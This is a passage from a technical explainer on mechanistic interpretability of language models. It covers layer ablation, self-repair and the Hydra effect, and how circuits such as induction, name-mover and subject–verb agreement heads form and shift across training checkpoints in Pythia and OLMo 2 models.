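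change = ‖(h_(l+1) − h_l) − (h'_(l+1) − h'_l)‖ / ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖

Here h' is the residual stream in the run with the bypass, and the double bars give the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that layer l added the same vector as in the normal run, and a value of 1 means that the change in what it added was as large as its normal contribution. For each pair of layers they kept the highest value over all positions and problems, because some layers may rely on others only occasionally.

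Bypassing a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers added. Bypassing one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, but it affected the model's current prediction about as strongly. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper layers are important for the current prediction but work mostly independently of one another.

They then bypassed a layer only at positions up to a chosen token and measured the effect only at later positions. Bypassing layers in the second half of the model, except for a few at the very top, had almost no effect on later tokens, so these layers seem not to produce intermediate results that the model uses further on in the text. At about the depth where this influence faded, logit lens readings began to approach the final output, and layers began to add less relative to the size of the residual stream.

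If models solve problems in steps, harder problems should depend on deeper layers, because each step needs the result of the one before. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_l:

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. If the layers of a four-layer model have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2. If all four were equally important, it would be 2.5. In the experiment, a layer's importance was its effect on computation at later tokens. The problems came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of linked facts. With 20 examples per level, the score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

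Two other tests gave similar results. In one, the researchers replaced a single token's residual stream at a given layer with an uninformative average, to find the last layer at which the model still needed that token. In multi-step sums, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps of the sum didn't use later layers. In the other test, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread similar computations over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) later found that the midway change from erasing information to strengthening it stays at about the same relative depth as models grow.

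The depth score, however, counts only a layer's effect on later tokens, so it leaves out extra work that improves only the current prediction. A difficult question could therefore need more layers at the answer position without changing the score. This may be why the score shows no trend, even though the tuned lens showed that some questions take more layers to settle than others.

Some models were exceptions. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work largely independently, and the model only began to combine information from earlier tokens around layer 40. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, but fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem made little difference. Transformers therefore don't have to use the same depth for every step, and whether they do may depend on the training data.

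### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Part of the robustness to removal comes from *self-repair*, in which later components change their output and compensate for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played.

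Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's output raises the logit of the model's top answer when it goes straight to the unembedding. The *total effect* is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the change spread through the later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

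In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made the attention heads of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there adds 1.0 to the logit, removing it lowers the logit by only about 0.3, so a removal curve understates the layer's direct effect.

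Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after an ablation. On average, the change in normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they warn against treating this figure as precise. They also observed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, ablation should be more reliable for the induction circuit than for many other computations, though any duplicate copies of the circuit elsewhere in the model could still compensate for its loss.

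More recent results cast doubt on the word "repair". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they adjusted their activity in steps between its value on a true statement and its value on a matching false one. The downstream response followed a nearly straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 68 responded reliably to the adjustment. Even in the intact model, 52 of these counteracted the main neurons' signal, and they did so less as the signal weakened.

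On this account, many apparent backups are counterweights that were active all along. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to a logit and a later layer subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first layer also removes the response, so the logit falls by 0.3, and the removal curve correctly measures the layer's net contribution. If a dormant backup instead adds 0.7 after the removal, the logit also falls by 0.3, but the layer was contributing the full 1.0 in the intact model. A single ablation gives the same result in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task at one token position, so we don't yet know how much of the Hydra effect is due to counterweights.

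*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the outputs of adjacent layers point in slightly opposite directions on average, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) traced almost all of this opposition to general damping that also shrinks random vectors, so it isn't good evidence that a layer corrects mistakes in the one below.

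A better way to find backups is to remove the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 Small and then looked for heads whose removal now hurt performance more than before. The method recovered known backup heads well, but less well when the set removed first included heads from outside the circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same method to search for replacements after removing the circuits that four models use to tell living things from objects. It found no compact circuit that could take over, although the search may have missed a more widely distributed backup.

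### Grammar in Llama 3.1 8B, four layers at a time

Cumulative ablation can target parts of layers instead of whole layers. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) divided the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four and changed only a small part of each layer's MLP.

Each neuron in question computes a number called a pre-activation, which then passes through a smooth function. For negative pre-activations, this function gives small negative outputs. Kong and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in each MLP's gate projection whose pre-activations differed most from a bell curve. For these "Wasserstein neurons", named after the measure of difference, they replaced every negative pre-activation with zero:

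a' = max(a, 0)

The experiment did not change positive pre-activations, the other 99% of neurons, or any attention heads. It therefore tests one small mechanism at different depths, not whether the model can handle grammar without those layers.

The grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE, pair a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. When Kong and colleagues perturbed one group of layers at a time, the early groups had much stronger effects than the later ones. Perturbing only the first four layers raised the error by 20% on words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a negative context.

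They then worked from the bottom up, perturbing the first group, then the first two, until all eight were included. Errors increased with every step, most of all for subject–verb agreement and for sentences that leave out words the reader has to fill in. Perturbing the later groups therefore still added some damage, but it is less clear how much was due to those groups, because their input from the lower layers was already altered. A top-down series might divide the damage differently. The evidence that the early groups matter is stronger, because they also caused the most damage when each group was perturbed alone.

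Early damage has more layers to spread through, so it might harm every ability rather than grammar in particular. Kong and colleagues partly addressed this with a control experiment on the whole model. They applied the same change to the 40% of neurons closest to a bell curve, which raised perplexity by about as much as changing the Wasserstein neurons did. Grammar stayed largely intact, while most other abilities, such as answering science questions, suffered more. The Wasserstein neurons therefore matter especially for grammar, though this control doesn't compare different depths.

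### When removal curves and lens curves disagree

Removing layers one at a time can give a very different curve from the logit lens, which in effect removes all later layers at once. The models Lad and colleagues studied kept most of their top predictions after losing one middle layer. In the models Lombardo and colleagues studied, the logit lens rarely ranked the model's final prediction first when about a fifth of the layers remained. Removing that whole top fifth would therefore change most of those models' top predictions, even if they could lose many of its layers individually. A learned lens did much better at the same depth, so the top layers probably serve in large part to put the output in the right format.

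The lens and layer removal disagree in a different way when the lens shows a prediction improving sharply at one layer, but removing that layer barely worsens the prediction. The improvement in the lens roughly corresponds to the layer's direct effect, so self-repair through backups or counterweights is a likely explanation. Researchers can check for a backup by removing the layer together with the later ones that respond to its absence. Until they do, the small effect of removing the layer is poor evidence that it isn't involved in the computation.

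Early layers typically show the opposite pattern, in which removing a layer makes the model's predictions much worse but the lens shows no change at that layer. In McGrath and colleagues' experiment, ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect. Early layers prepare information that later layers turn into a prediction, and a lens that predicts the next token can miss that preparation entirely.

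Removing layer 1 breaks the whole model, so defining a computation's onset as the first layer whose removal damages it would place almost every onset in layer 1. To establish that one ability begins in an earlier layer than another, researchers have to show that removing a layer harms that ability more than it harms prediction in general. They can do this, for example, by comparing the removal with another ablation that raises perplexity by the same amount.

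## Finding when a circuit forms during training

Lenses and ablation can locate a computation within a model's layers for one set of weights. To find when the computation formed, researchers repeat these tests on checkpoints from a single training run and look for where the result changes. The *formation time* is the first checkpoint at which a chosen measure passes a threshold and stays above it. Like an onset layer, it depends on the measure and the threshold, but it also depends on which checkpoints were saved.

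### The bump in the training loss

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They measured how much each model gained from earlier text with an *in-context learning score*:

score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

Loss is prediction error, here averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4. A more negative score means the extra context improves the model's predictions more.

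In every model with more than one layer, most of this gain appeared abruptly, early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump there.

To test whether induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture in ways that affected whether and when the heads could form. The gain shifted to match. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers consider the causal evidence strong for small models made only of attention heads. For large models with MLPs, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is correlational. Anything else that formed during the same period, such as function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of a task, could produce the same correlation.

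The point in training when induction heads form is unusually easy to find because researchers can test for them directly with repeated random tokens. For most behaviours, researchers first have to find out which components matter.

### From checkpoints to a formation time

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models. Their procedure shows the usual steps:

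1. Choose a behaviour and a measure of it. In *indirect object identification* (IOI), a prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names. "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to", for example, should continue with "Mary". The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Find a circuit at each checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much the measure would change if a connection between two components carried activations from a corrupted prompt, one in which "Mary" gave the drink. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.
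3. Confirm the circuit by intervention. The basic test corrupts every connection outside the circuit and checks that the model still answers correctly. A finer test, *path patching*, changes what one head sends to chosen later components and measures the effect on the output.
4. Score the components for the job they are thought to do, and date the rise of that score.

The invented scores below show how much depends on the last step. Heads A and B can both copy a name, and the last column is the sum of their scores.

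| Step | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Copying forms at step 1,000 if the threshold for the total score is 0.1, at step 2,000 if it is 0.5, and at step 3,000 if it is 0.7. If a threshold of 0.5 applies to single heads instead, head B forms at step 20,000, and head A has no formation time because its score falls back. The model can therefore copy names long before the head that copies them in the finished model has formed.

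The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a circuit's formation can be dated. From step 1,000 onwards, Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. A head that forms at step 1,100 is dated to step 2,000, nearly twice the true value, while one that forms at step 100,100 is dated less than 1% too late. Heads that form at steps 1,100 and 1,900 get the same date, so the checkpoints don't show which formed first. The earlier checkpoints, whose step numbers double each time, cover only the first 1.1 billion tokens, so they don't help here.

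If a model's early checkpoints are missing, we can tell only that a part present at the first available checkpoint formed by then. If the table began at step 20,000, copying would seem to have been there from the start, and there would be almost no evidence of head A's role in it.

### Pythia's heads change while the algorithm stays

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training. In larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, they tested only behaviour. The tasks were IOI, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

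All but the smallest model ended up about equally good at each task, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks sooner. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The two largest learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

The heads behind these behaviours also formed at similar times in models of different sizes. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and learned the year task immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the same time as induction heads. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of an IOI prompt, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the task. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already occurred,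 formed over the same period but at varying speeds.

These times are approximate because Pythia has only three public checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The similarity across sizes may also come from the training data, which all Pythia models share. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn the most frequently used skills first.

Individual heads often lost their functions later in training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head was head 9 of layer 5 until late in training, when its score fell and the score of head 0 in layer 11 rose. The circuit studies in this section number layers from 0, so layer 11 is the last of 12. Taking the layer from the finished model and the date from when successor behaviour first appeared would therefore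 combine measurements of two different heads.

Performance stayed steady through these changes. Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm the models use at the end of training to see whether the method of solving IOI had changed. Induction heads, and in most models duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this on to the name movers, which attend to "Mary" and copy it. Copy-suppression heads make the model less likely to output "John".

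For each of these three steps, they measured what share of the effect came from heads of the expected types. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. The shares did not shift dramatically after the circuit had formed. These measures would miss a change in how heads of one type work, but they show that the overall division of functions between head types remained even after many individual heads had dropped out of the circuit.

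Tigges and colleagues also compared whole circuits using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten components with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. Similarity to the final circuit rose over training but fluctuated between checkpoints. Some of the fluctuation may come from the 80% cut-off, since a small change in score can remove a component near the boundary. Larger models had more stable circuits, though the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training.

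### Subject–verb agreement moves to another head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced subject-verb agreement down to single neurons in the 16-layer Pythia-1B and in ten 24-layer Pythia-410M models trained from different random seeds. A model should assign a higher probability to "is" than to "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet". It passes only if it gets both right.

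Up to step 512, every model preferred the singular verb whatever the subject, so none reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B scored 99.0% and the smaller models had a median of 96.9%. Accuracy was slightly lower at the end of training, at 94.8% for Pythia-1B and a median of 91.7% for the smaller models. Subject-verb agreement, judged by behaviour, therefore formed within the first 2% of training.

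To find the parts responsible, Yao and colleagues measured the *agreement gap* G, the average log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They then changed a component in two ways:

necessity = (G − G_mean) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

G_mean is the gap after replacing the component's output with its average. G_swap is the gap after inserting its output from the matching sentence with the other subject. G_other is the gap when the model's input is that other sentence, with the verbs still compared in the original order. In the finished Pythia-1B, G is 3.48 and G_other is −3.48. Replacing the output of head 7 in layer 13 with its average lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Inserting its output from the other sentence lowers the gap to −1.25, so its sufficiency is 68%.

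At first, that head had little to do with agreement, and heads 7 and 2 of layer 15, the last layer, carried almost all the information about the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, the layer-13 head had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training, with head 2 of layer 15 as a weaker second channel. Neurons that had worked with the old main head gradually switched to the layer-13 head. In all eleven models, the three most important heads at the end of training were not the same three as at step 2,000.

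The number of neurons involved also tended to fall, though unevenly. Yao and colleagues counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject they needed for 50% necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B the count was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The neurons were more stable than the heads that carried their signal, and 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were still in the set at the end.

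The circuit for the finished model consists of 18 neurons and one head. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 represent the subject's number, the layer-13 head moves it, and eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 affect the choice of verb. This circuit reached 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency. The head plus all the neurons in those layers, about 6,000 times as many, reached 83% and 88%. The circuit includes some neurons chosen by hand and omits the weaker channel, so it covers the main route but not everything the model does.

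### Copying forms before suppression

A model can also get worse at a task before it gets better. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested which of the two names in an IOI prompt Pythia models prefer. Accuracy started near 50%, then fell to 31.7% in Pythia-160M and 29.3% in Pythia-410M at step 2,000, and to 36.3% in Pythia-1B at step 1,000, before rising to near 100%. In Pythia-160M, prediction error on ordinary text kept falling throughout. Nine other training runs of that model, with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, had the same dip. At the low point of the original run, the model's top prediction was neither name on 98.67% of prompts, so the dip would hardly show in the text the model writes.

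Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip to copying heads that raise the logit of the repeated name. They selected these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. This moved the logit difference towards the correct name by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in Pythia-410M and 0.38 in Pythia-1B. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads raised the new name's logit instead, which shows that they copy names.

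In Pythia-160M, the copying heads include head 6 of layer 4, which Tigges and colleagues classed as an early name mover. At step 2,000, this head belongs to a group that pushes the model towards the wrong name, so a high score for copying names doesn't show that a head helps with the task.

At this point, the models did not yet suppress the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin found the head that helped most at the end of training and traced it back through training. In Pythia-160M, this is head 9 of layer 8. Its attention to the second mention of the repeated name rose from 0.009 at step 2,000 to 0.85 at step 3,000 and 0.93 at the end. Its direct effect on that name's logit was −0.03, −1.34 and −6.22 at the same points. If a head counts as formed when a measure reaches half its final value, this head forms at step 3,000 by its attention but later by its direct effect.

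They also copied the final weights of this one head into the model from step 2,000, which raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. The late-forming head is therefore an important part of the recovery, but not all of it.

Public checkpoints are too far apart to date the two computations precisely, so Dahiya and Blondin also used a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. When they applied the same intervention to both groups of heads, copying had a reliable effect at step 1,800 and suppression at step 6,000. Copying was already harmful at the earliest checkpoint in this comparison, so it may have begun sooner. They say checkpoint spacing limits the precision of both dates.

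### In-context learning in OLMo 2

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a task in which the model has to learn arbitrary labels from the prompt. Each line but the last gives a sentence and a label, for example "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The last line gives a new sentence without a label.

Gao and Gao worked out the circuit mainly in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Duplicate-token heads in layers 1 to 9 detect whether any label has occurred twice. Writer heads in layers 10 to 23 add the class of each sentence to the residual stream at its label. Pooling heads in layers 20 to 23 gather the signal that a label has repeated. Reader heads in layers 21 to 29 compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and retrieve the matching label. Copier heads in layers 30 to 35 help turn that label into a prediction. If no label has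 repeated, the reader heads attend mostly to the first token, an attention sink, and the model tends not to produce a label. Gao and Gao call this the null action.

To see when these abilities appear, they tested six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and five of the 7-billion-parameter one, with thirty prompts of each kind at each checkpoint. Both models already copied repeated labels at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 and 42 billion tokens respectively. Removing sixteen duplicate-token heads from the smaller model at that checkpoint lowered the correct label's log-probability advantage from +0.11 to −1.96.

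The null action, giving no label when none repeats, came later in the smaller model. That model still gave a label on 60–73% of such prompts up to 315 billion tokens, but on only 3–17% from 839 billion onwards. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was already at 17% at its first checkpoint. Matching labels by class came last. By 630 billion tokens, the larger model preferred the right label, with 67% accuracy, but the smaller model never did.

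Neither model alone shows the full order in which copying, the null action and matching form. Copying and the null action are already present at the larger model's first checkpoint, so their order in that model is unknown, and matching never appears in the smaller model. The dates for the null action and matching also come from the models' outputs, not from the heads that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B.

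Gao and Gao argue that the parts have to appear in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Their experiments with a small four-layer transformer cast doubt on part of this argument. When the labels in its training data were always consistent, the model learned to match by class without developing the null action, a signal that holds back the answer. The null action appeared only when Gao and Gao made the answers to prompts without repeated labels unpredictable. The order in OLMo 2 may therefore reflect its training data.

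### Layers and times side by side

The table lists the layers of the main parts in these studies and when those parts form during training. The layers in the OLMo 2 rows are from Qwen3-4B, because Gao and Gao don't give them for OLMo 2.

| Part | Model | Layers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover head | Pythia-160M | 4 | from about 4 to 30 billion tokens |
| Main successor head | Pythia-160M | 5, then 11 | changes late in training |
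| Main agreement head | Pythia-1B | 15, then 13 | early in training, then by step 18,000 (38 billion tokens) |
| Copying heads | Pythia-160M, 410M, 1B | 2–11, 10–20, 3–15 | harmful at steps 2,000, 2,000 and 1,000 |
| Suppressing head | Pythia-160M, 410M, 1B | 8, 12, 11 | weak at those steps, strong later |
| Copying a repeated label | OLMo 2 1B, 7B | 1–9 (duplicate-token heads) | present at 21 and 42 billion tokens |
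| Null action | OLMo 2 1B, 7B | 20–23 (pooling heads) | 315–839 billion tokens; present at 42 billion |
| Matching by class | OLMo 2 1B, 7B | 10–23 (writers), 21–29 (readers) | never; by 630 billion tokens |

Copying comes before suppression in training, but whether it also comes first in depth depends on which layer represents a group of heads. If it is the group's lowest layer, copying comes first in all three Pythia models, because the lowest copying head is below the suppressing head in each. But 7 of the 21 copying heads in Pythia-160M are above the suppressing head, as are 10 of 17 in Pythia-410M and 7 of 22 in Pythia-1B. If the median layer represents the group, copying comes after suppression in Pythia-410M, with copying at layer 14 and suppression at layer 12.

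In the agreement circuit, the head that took over later is in layer 13, below the earlier head in layer 15. The layer 13 head can pass the subject's number to neurons in layers 14 and 15, while the layer 15 head has no later layer to process its output. Formation times in OLMo 2 do rise with the layers found in Qwen3-4B, but this is weak evidence because the times and layers come from different models. The duplicate-token heads also mark only the lowest layers involved in copying a label, since heads in later layers must still raise the label's logit.

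### Following features with crosscoders

Heads and neurons keep the same address throughout training, but the direction that represents a concept, such as "plural noun", can change. A *sparse autoencoder* finds such directions by describing each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. If researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, however, they get separate sets of features with no built-in match between them. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one shared set for several checkpoints:

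f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Here x_c is the activation at checkpoint c for a given token. The matrices E_c combine the activations from all the checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths, f, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The matrix D_c then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

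loss = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖D_(c,i)‖

D_(c,i) is the vector that feature i adds at checkpoint c. Each checkpoint contributes to the penalty, so a feature that is useful at only one checkpoint can have a vector near zero at the others.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. They chose checkpoints around changes in grammatical accuracy or in the activations. For Pythia, they compared checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, two or three at a time. Its accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off.

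For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would shift the model's preference from the right verb to the wrong one. This is the feature's *indirect effect*, IE. They then compared its size across checkpoints:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

A feature for the word "woman" scored 0.55 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.10 at 4 billion and 0.34 at 286 billion, so it mattered most at 1 billion. Other features important at that point responded to word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists". By 4 billion tokens, more general features had appeared, including one for plural nouns that refer to people. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion tokens, long after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo-1B changed in a similar way over a longer period.

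During BLOOM-1B's training, features shared between several languages replaced features that served only one. Languages in the Latin script shared the most features, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer. Many of the features Hindi did share with other languages responded to punctuation.

RelIE gives the share of an effect at each checkpoint, not its size, so effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 produce the same scores as effects of 1, 1 and 8. It also counts features that hurt performance the same as features that help. The finding that features shift from specific to abstract depends on human descriptions of what activates them, which Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge are partly subjective. And because they studied only the middle layer, they can't tell whether a concept that appeared there was new to the model or had moved from another layer.

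### Why an early circuit may not last

Training rewards better predictions regardless of which heads produce them, so if two heads can do the same job, it can move from one to the other without raising the loss. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance steady when this happens, but they didn't test this. Yao and colleagues suggest that the diffuse early circuit acts as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one, which is also untested. Disruptions in training may also matter, since two of their ten smaller models had sudden spikes in loss, and the number of neurons needed for agreement jumped at the same points.

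A head's effect can also change during training because the components around it have changed, even though the head stays in the same place in the network. In Pythia-160M, the group of copying heads that was harmful at step 2,000 later became useful. In the finished 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, removing the duplicate-token heads made the model give a label on 73% of prompts without repeated labels, up from 17%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing these heads also raised that share early in training but lowered it by the end.

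Researchers can trace a finished circuit back through earlier checkpoints to find when its parts formed, but this misses heads that helped perform the task earlier in training and then stopped. A new search at every checkpoint can find those heads, although Tigges and colleagues caution that circuits found before a model can do the task generally mean little.

Dahiya and Blondin chose their copying heads at the low point and their suppressing head at the end of training. This choice partly determined the order they found, because it would have excluded a suppressing head that was active early and later lost its role. The below-chance accuracy shows that any such head was too weak to offset the copying, and the weight transplant shows that the late head learned something the early model needed.

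Depth order describes the finished model, so it should be compared with the training steps at which the components still used in that model formed. For agreement in Pythia-1B, layer 13 corresponds to step 18,000, when its head had become dominant, and layer 15 corresponds to step 2,000, when the model could already do the task.

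## How the depth profile changes during training

A *depth profile* is one measurement repeated at every layer of a model, such as the accuracy of a probe or the damage from bypassing the layer. Circuit studies follow particular attention heads through training. Measuring the whole profile at successive checkpoints shows how the division of work between layers changes, and it lets readers compare depth order with training order in one table.

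### A grid of layers and checkpoints

The table below gives hypothetical probe scores for one computation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each row is a layer and each column is a checkpoint.

| | 1 billion tokens | 3 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Layer 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

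With a threshold of 0.5, the onset layer in the last column is layer 2. The formation time is 3 billion tokens, when layer 4 becomes the first layer to pass the threshold. In the grid, layer 2 doesn't pass until 100 billion tokens, so the version of the computation that the finished model has in layer 2 forms later than the computation itself.

The browser tool by Okada and colleagues draws grids like this from logit lens readings, and can colour each cell by the checkpoint at which it first gives its final answer. At step 8,000 in the six-layer Pythia-70M, "Tokyo" was the top prediction only in layer 6. By the end of training, it was also the top prediction in layer 5, while layer 4 gave "capital" and layer 3 gave "business". The onset layer had moved from 6 to 5, although part of the shift may come from changes in the unembedding.

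A first success can also be temporary. The same model completed "Water is made of hydrogen and" with "oxygen" at step 8,000 but not at the end of training, so this fact has no formation time.

### Comparing the two orders

Each computation has an onset layer and a formation time, and a rank correlation measures how well the two orders match. Here are four invented computations:

| Computation | Onset layer | Formation time (billion tokens) | Rank by layer | Rank by time | Difference in rank, d |
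|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 12 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation uses the squared differences in rank, where n is the number of computations:

Spearman = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of computations and asks whether the two orders agree on which comes first. They agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on B and C:

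Kendall = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Both numbers look high, but four points are weak evidence. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8. Chance would therefore produce a correlation that high one time in six, and a perfect match one time in 24. With ten computations, a correlation of at least 0.8 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

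Missing checkpoints can also hide a disagreement with the order by layer. If the first checkpoint came at 5 billion tokens, A, B and C would tie, and the three remaining pairs, which all include D, would agree with that order.

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to tell apart two versions of a sentence. The probes covered all 16 layers of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at 37 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. The table gives four dates, each the first step at which probe accuracy, averaged over all layers, reached 70%. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that saw only which words each sentence contained.

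| Contrast | Example | Step | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 | 86% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone | 5,000 | 63% |
| Grammar | normal or scrambled word order | 6,000 | 59% |

Simple distinctions seem to form before complex ones. But the order of the steps also matches the last column exactly, so it may only reflect how easily each distinction can be detected from word choice, as Reblitz-Richardson points out. The third step listed also varied from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how the sentences were split between training and testing the probe, which is enough to reverse the order of the last two rows.

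After step 4,000, accuracy on the moral-word test was near its ceiling in every layer, so it barely differed between layers. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and measured how much each layer's probe could tolerate. Probes on late layers tolerated roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as probes on early ones. However, activations in late layers are also about 8 times larger, so the same noise disturbs them less. After correcting for size, the ratio fell to about 2.

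*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) measured nine kinds of structure, from raw acoustics to grammar, in every layer of six models trained on spoken Dutch. In the four models whose training targets were close to the sound itself, acoustics, speech sounds and syllables peaked one after another in the earlier layers, while word and grammar measures mostly peaked together in layer 7 of 12. Acoustics also emerged first during training and grammar last, so the order in training broadly matched the order across layers.

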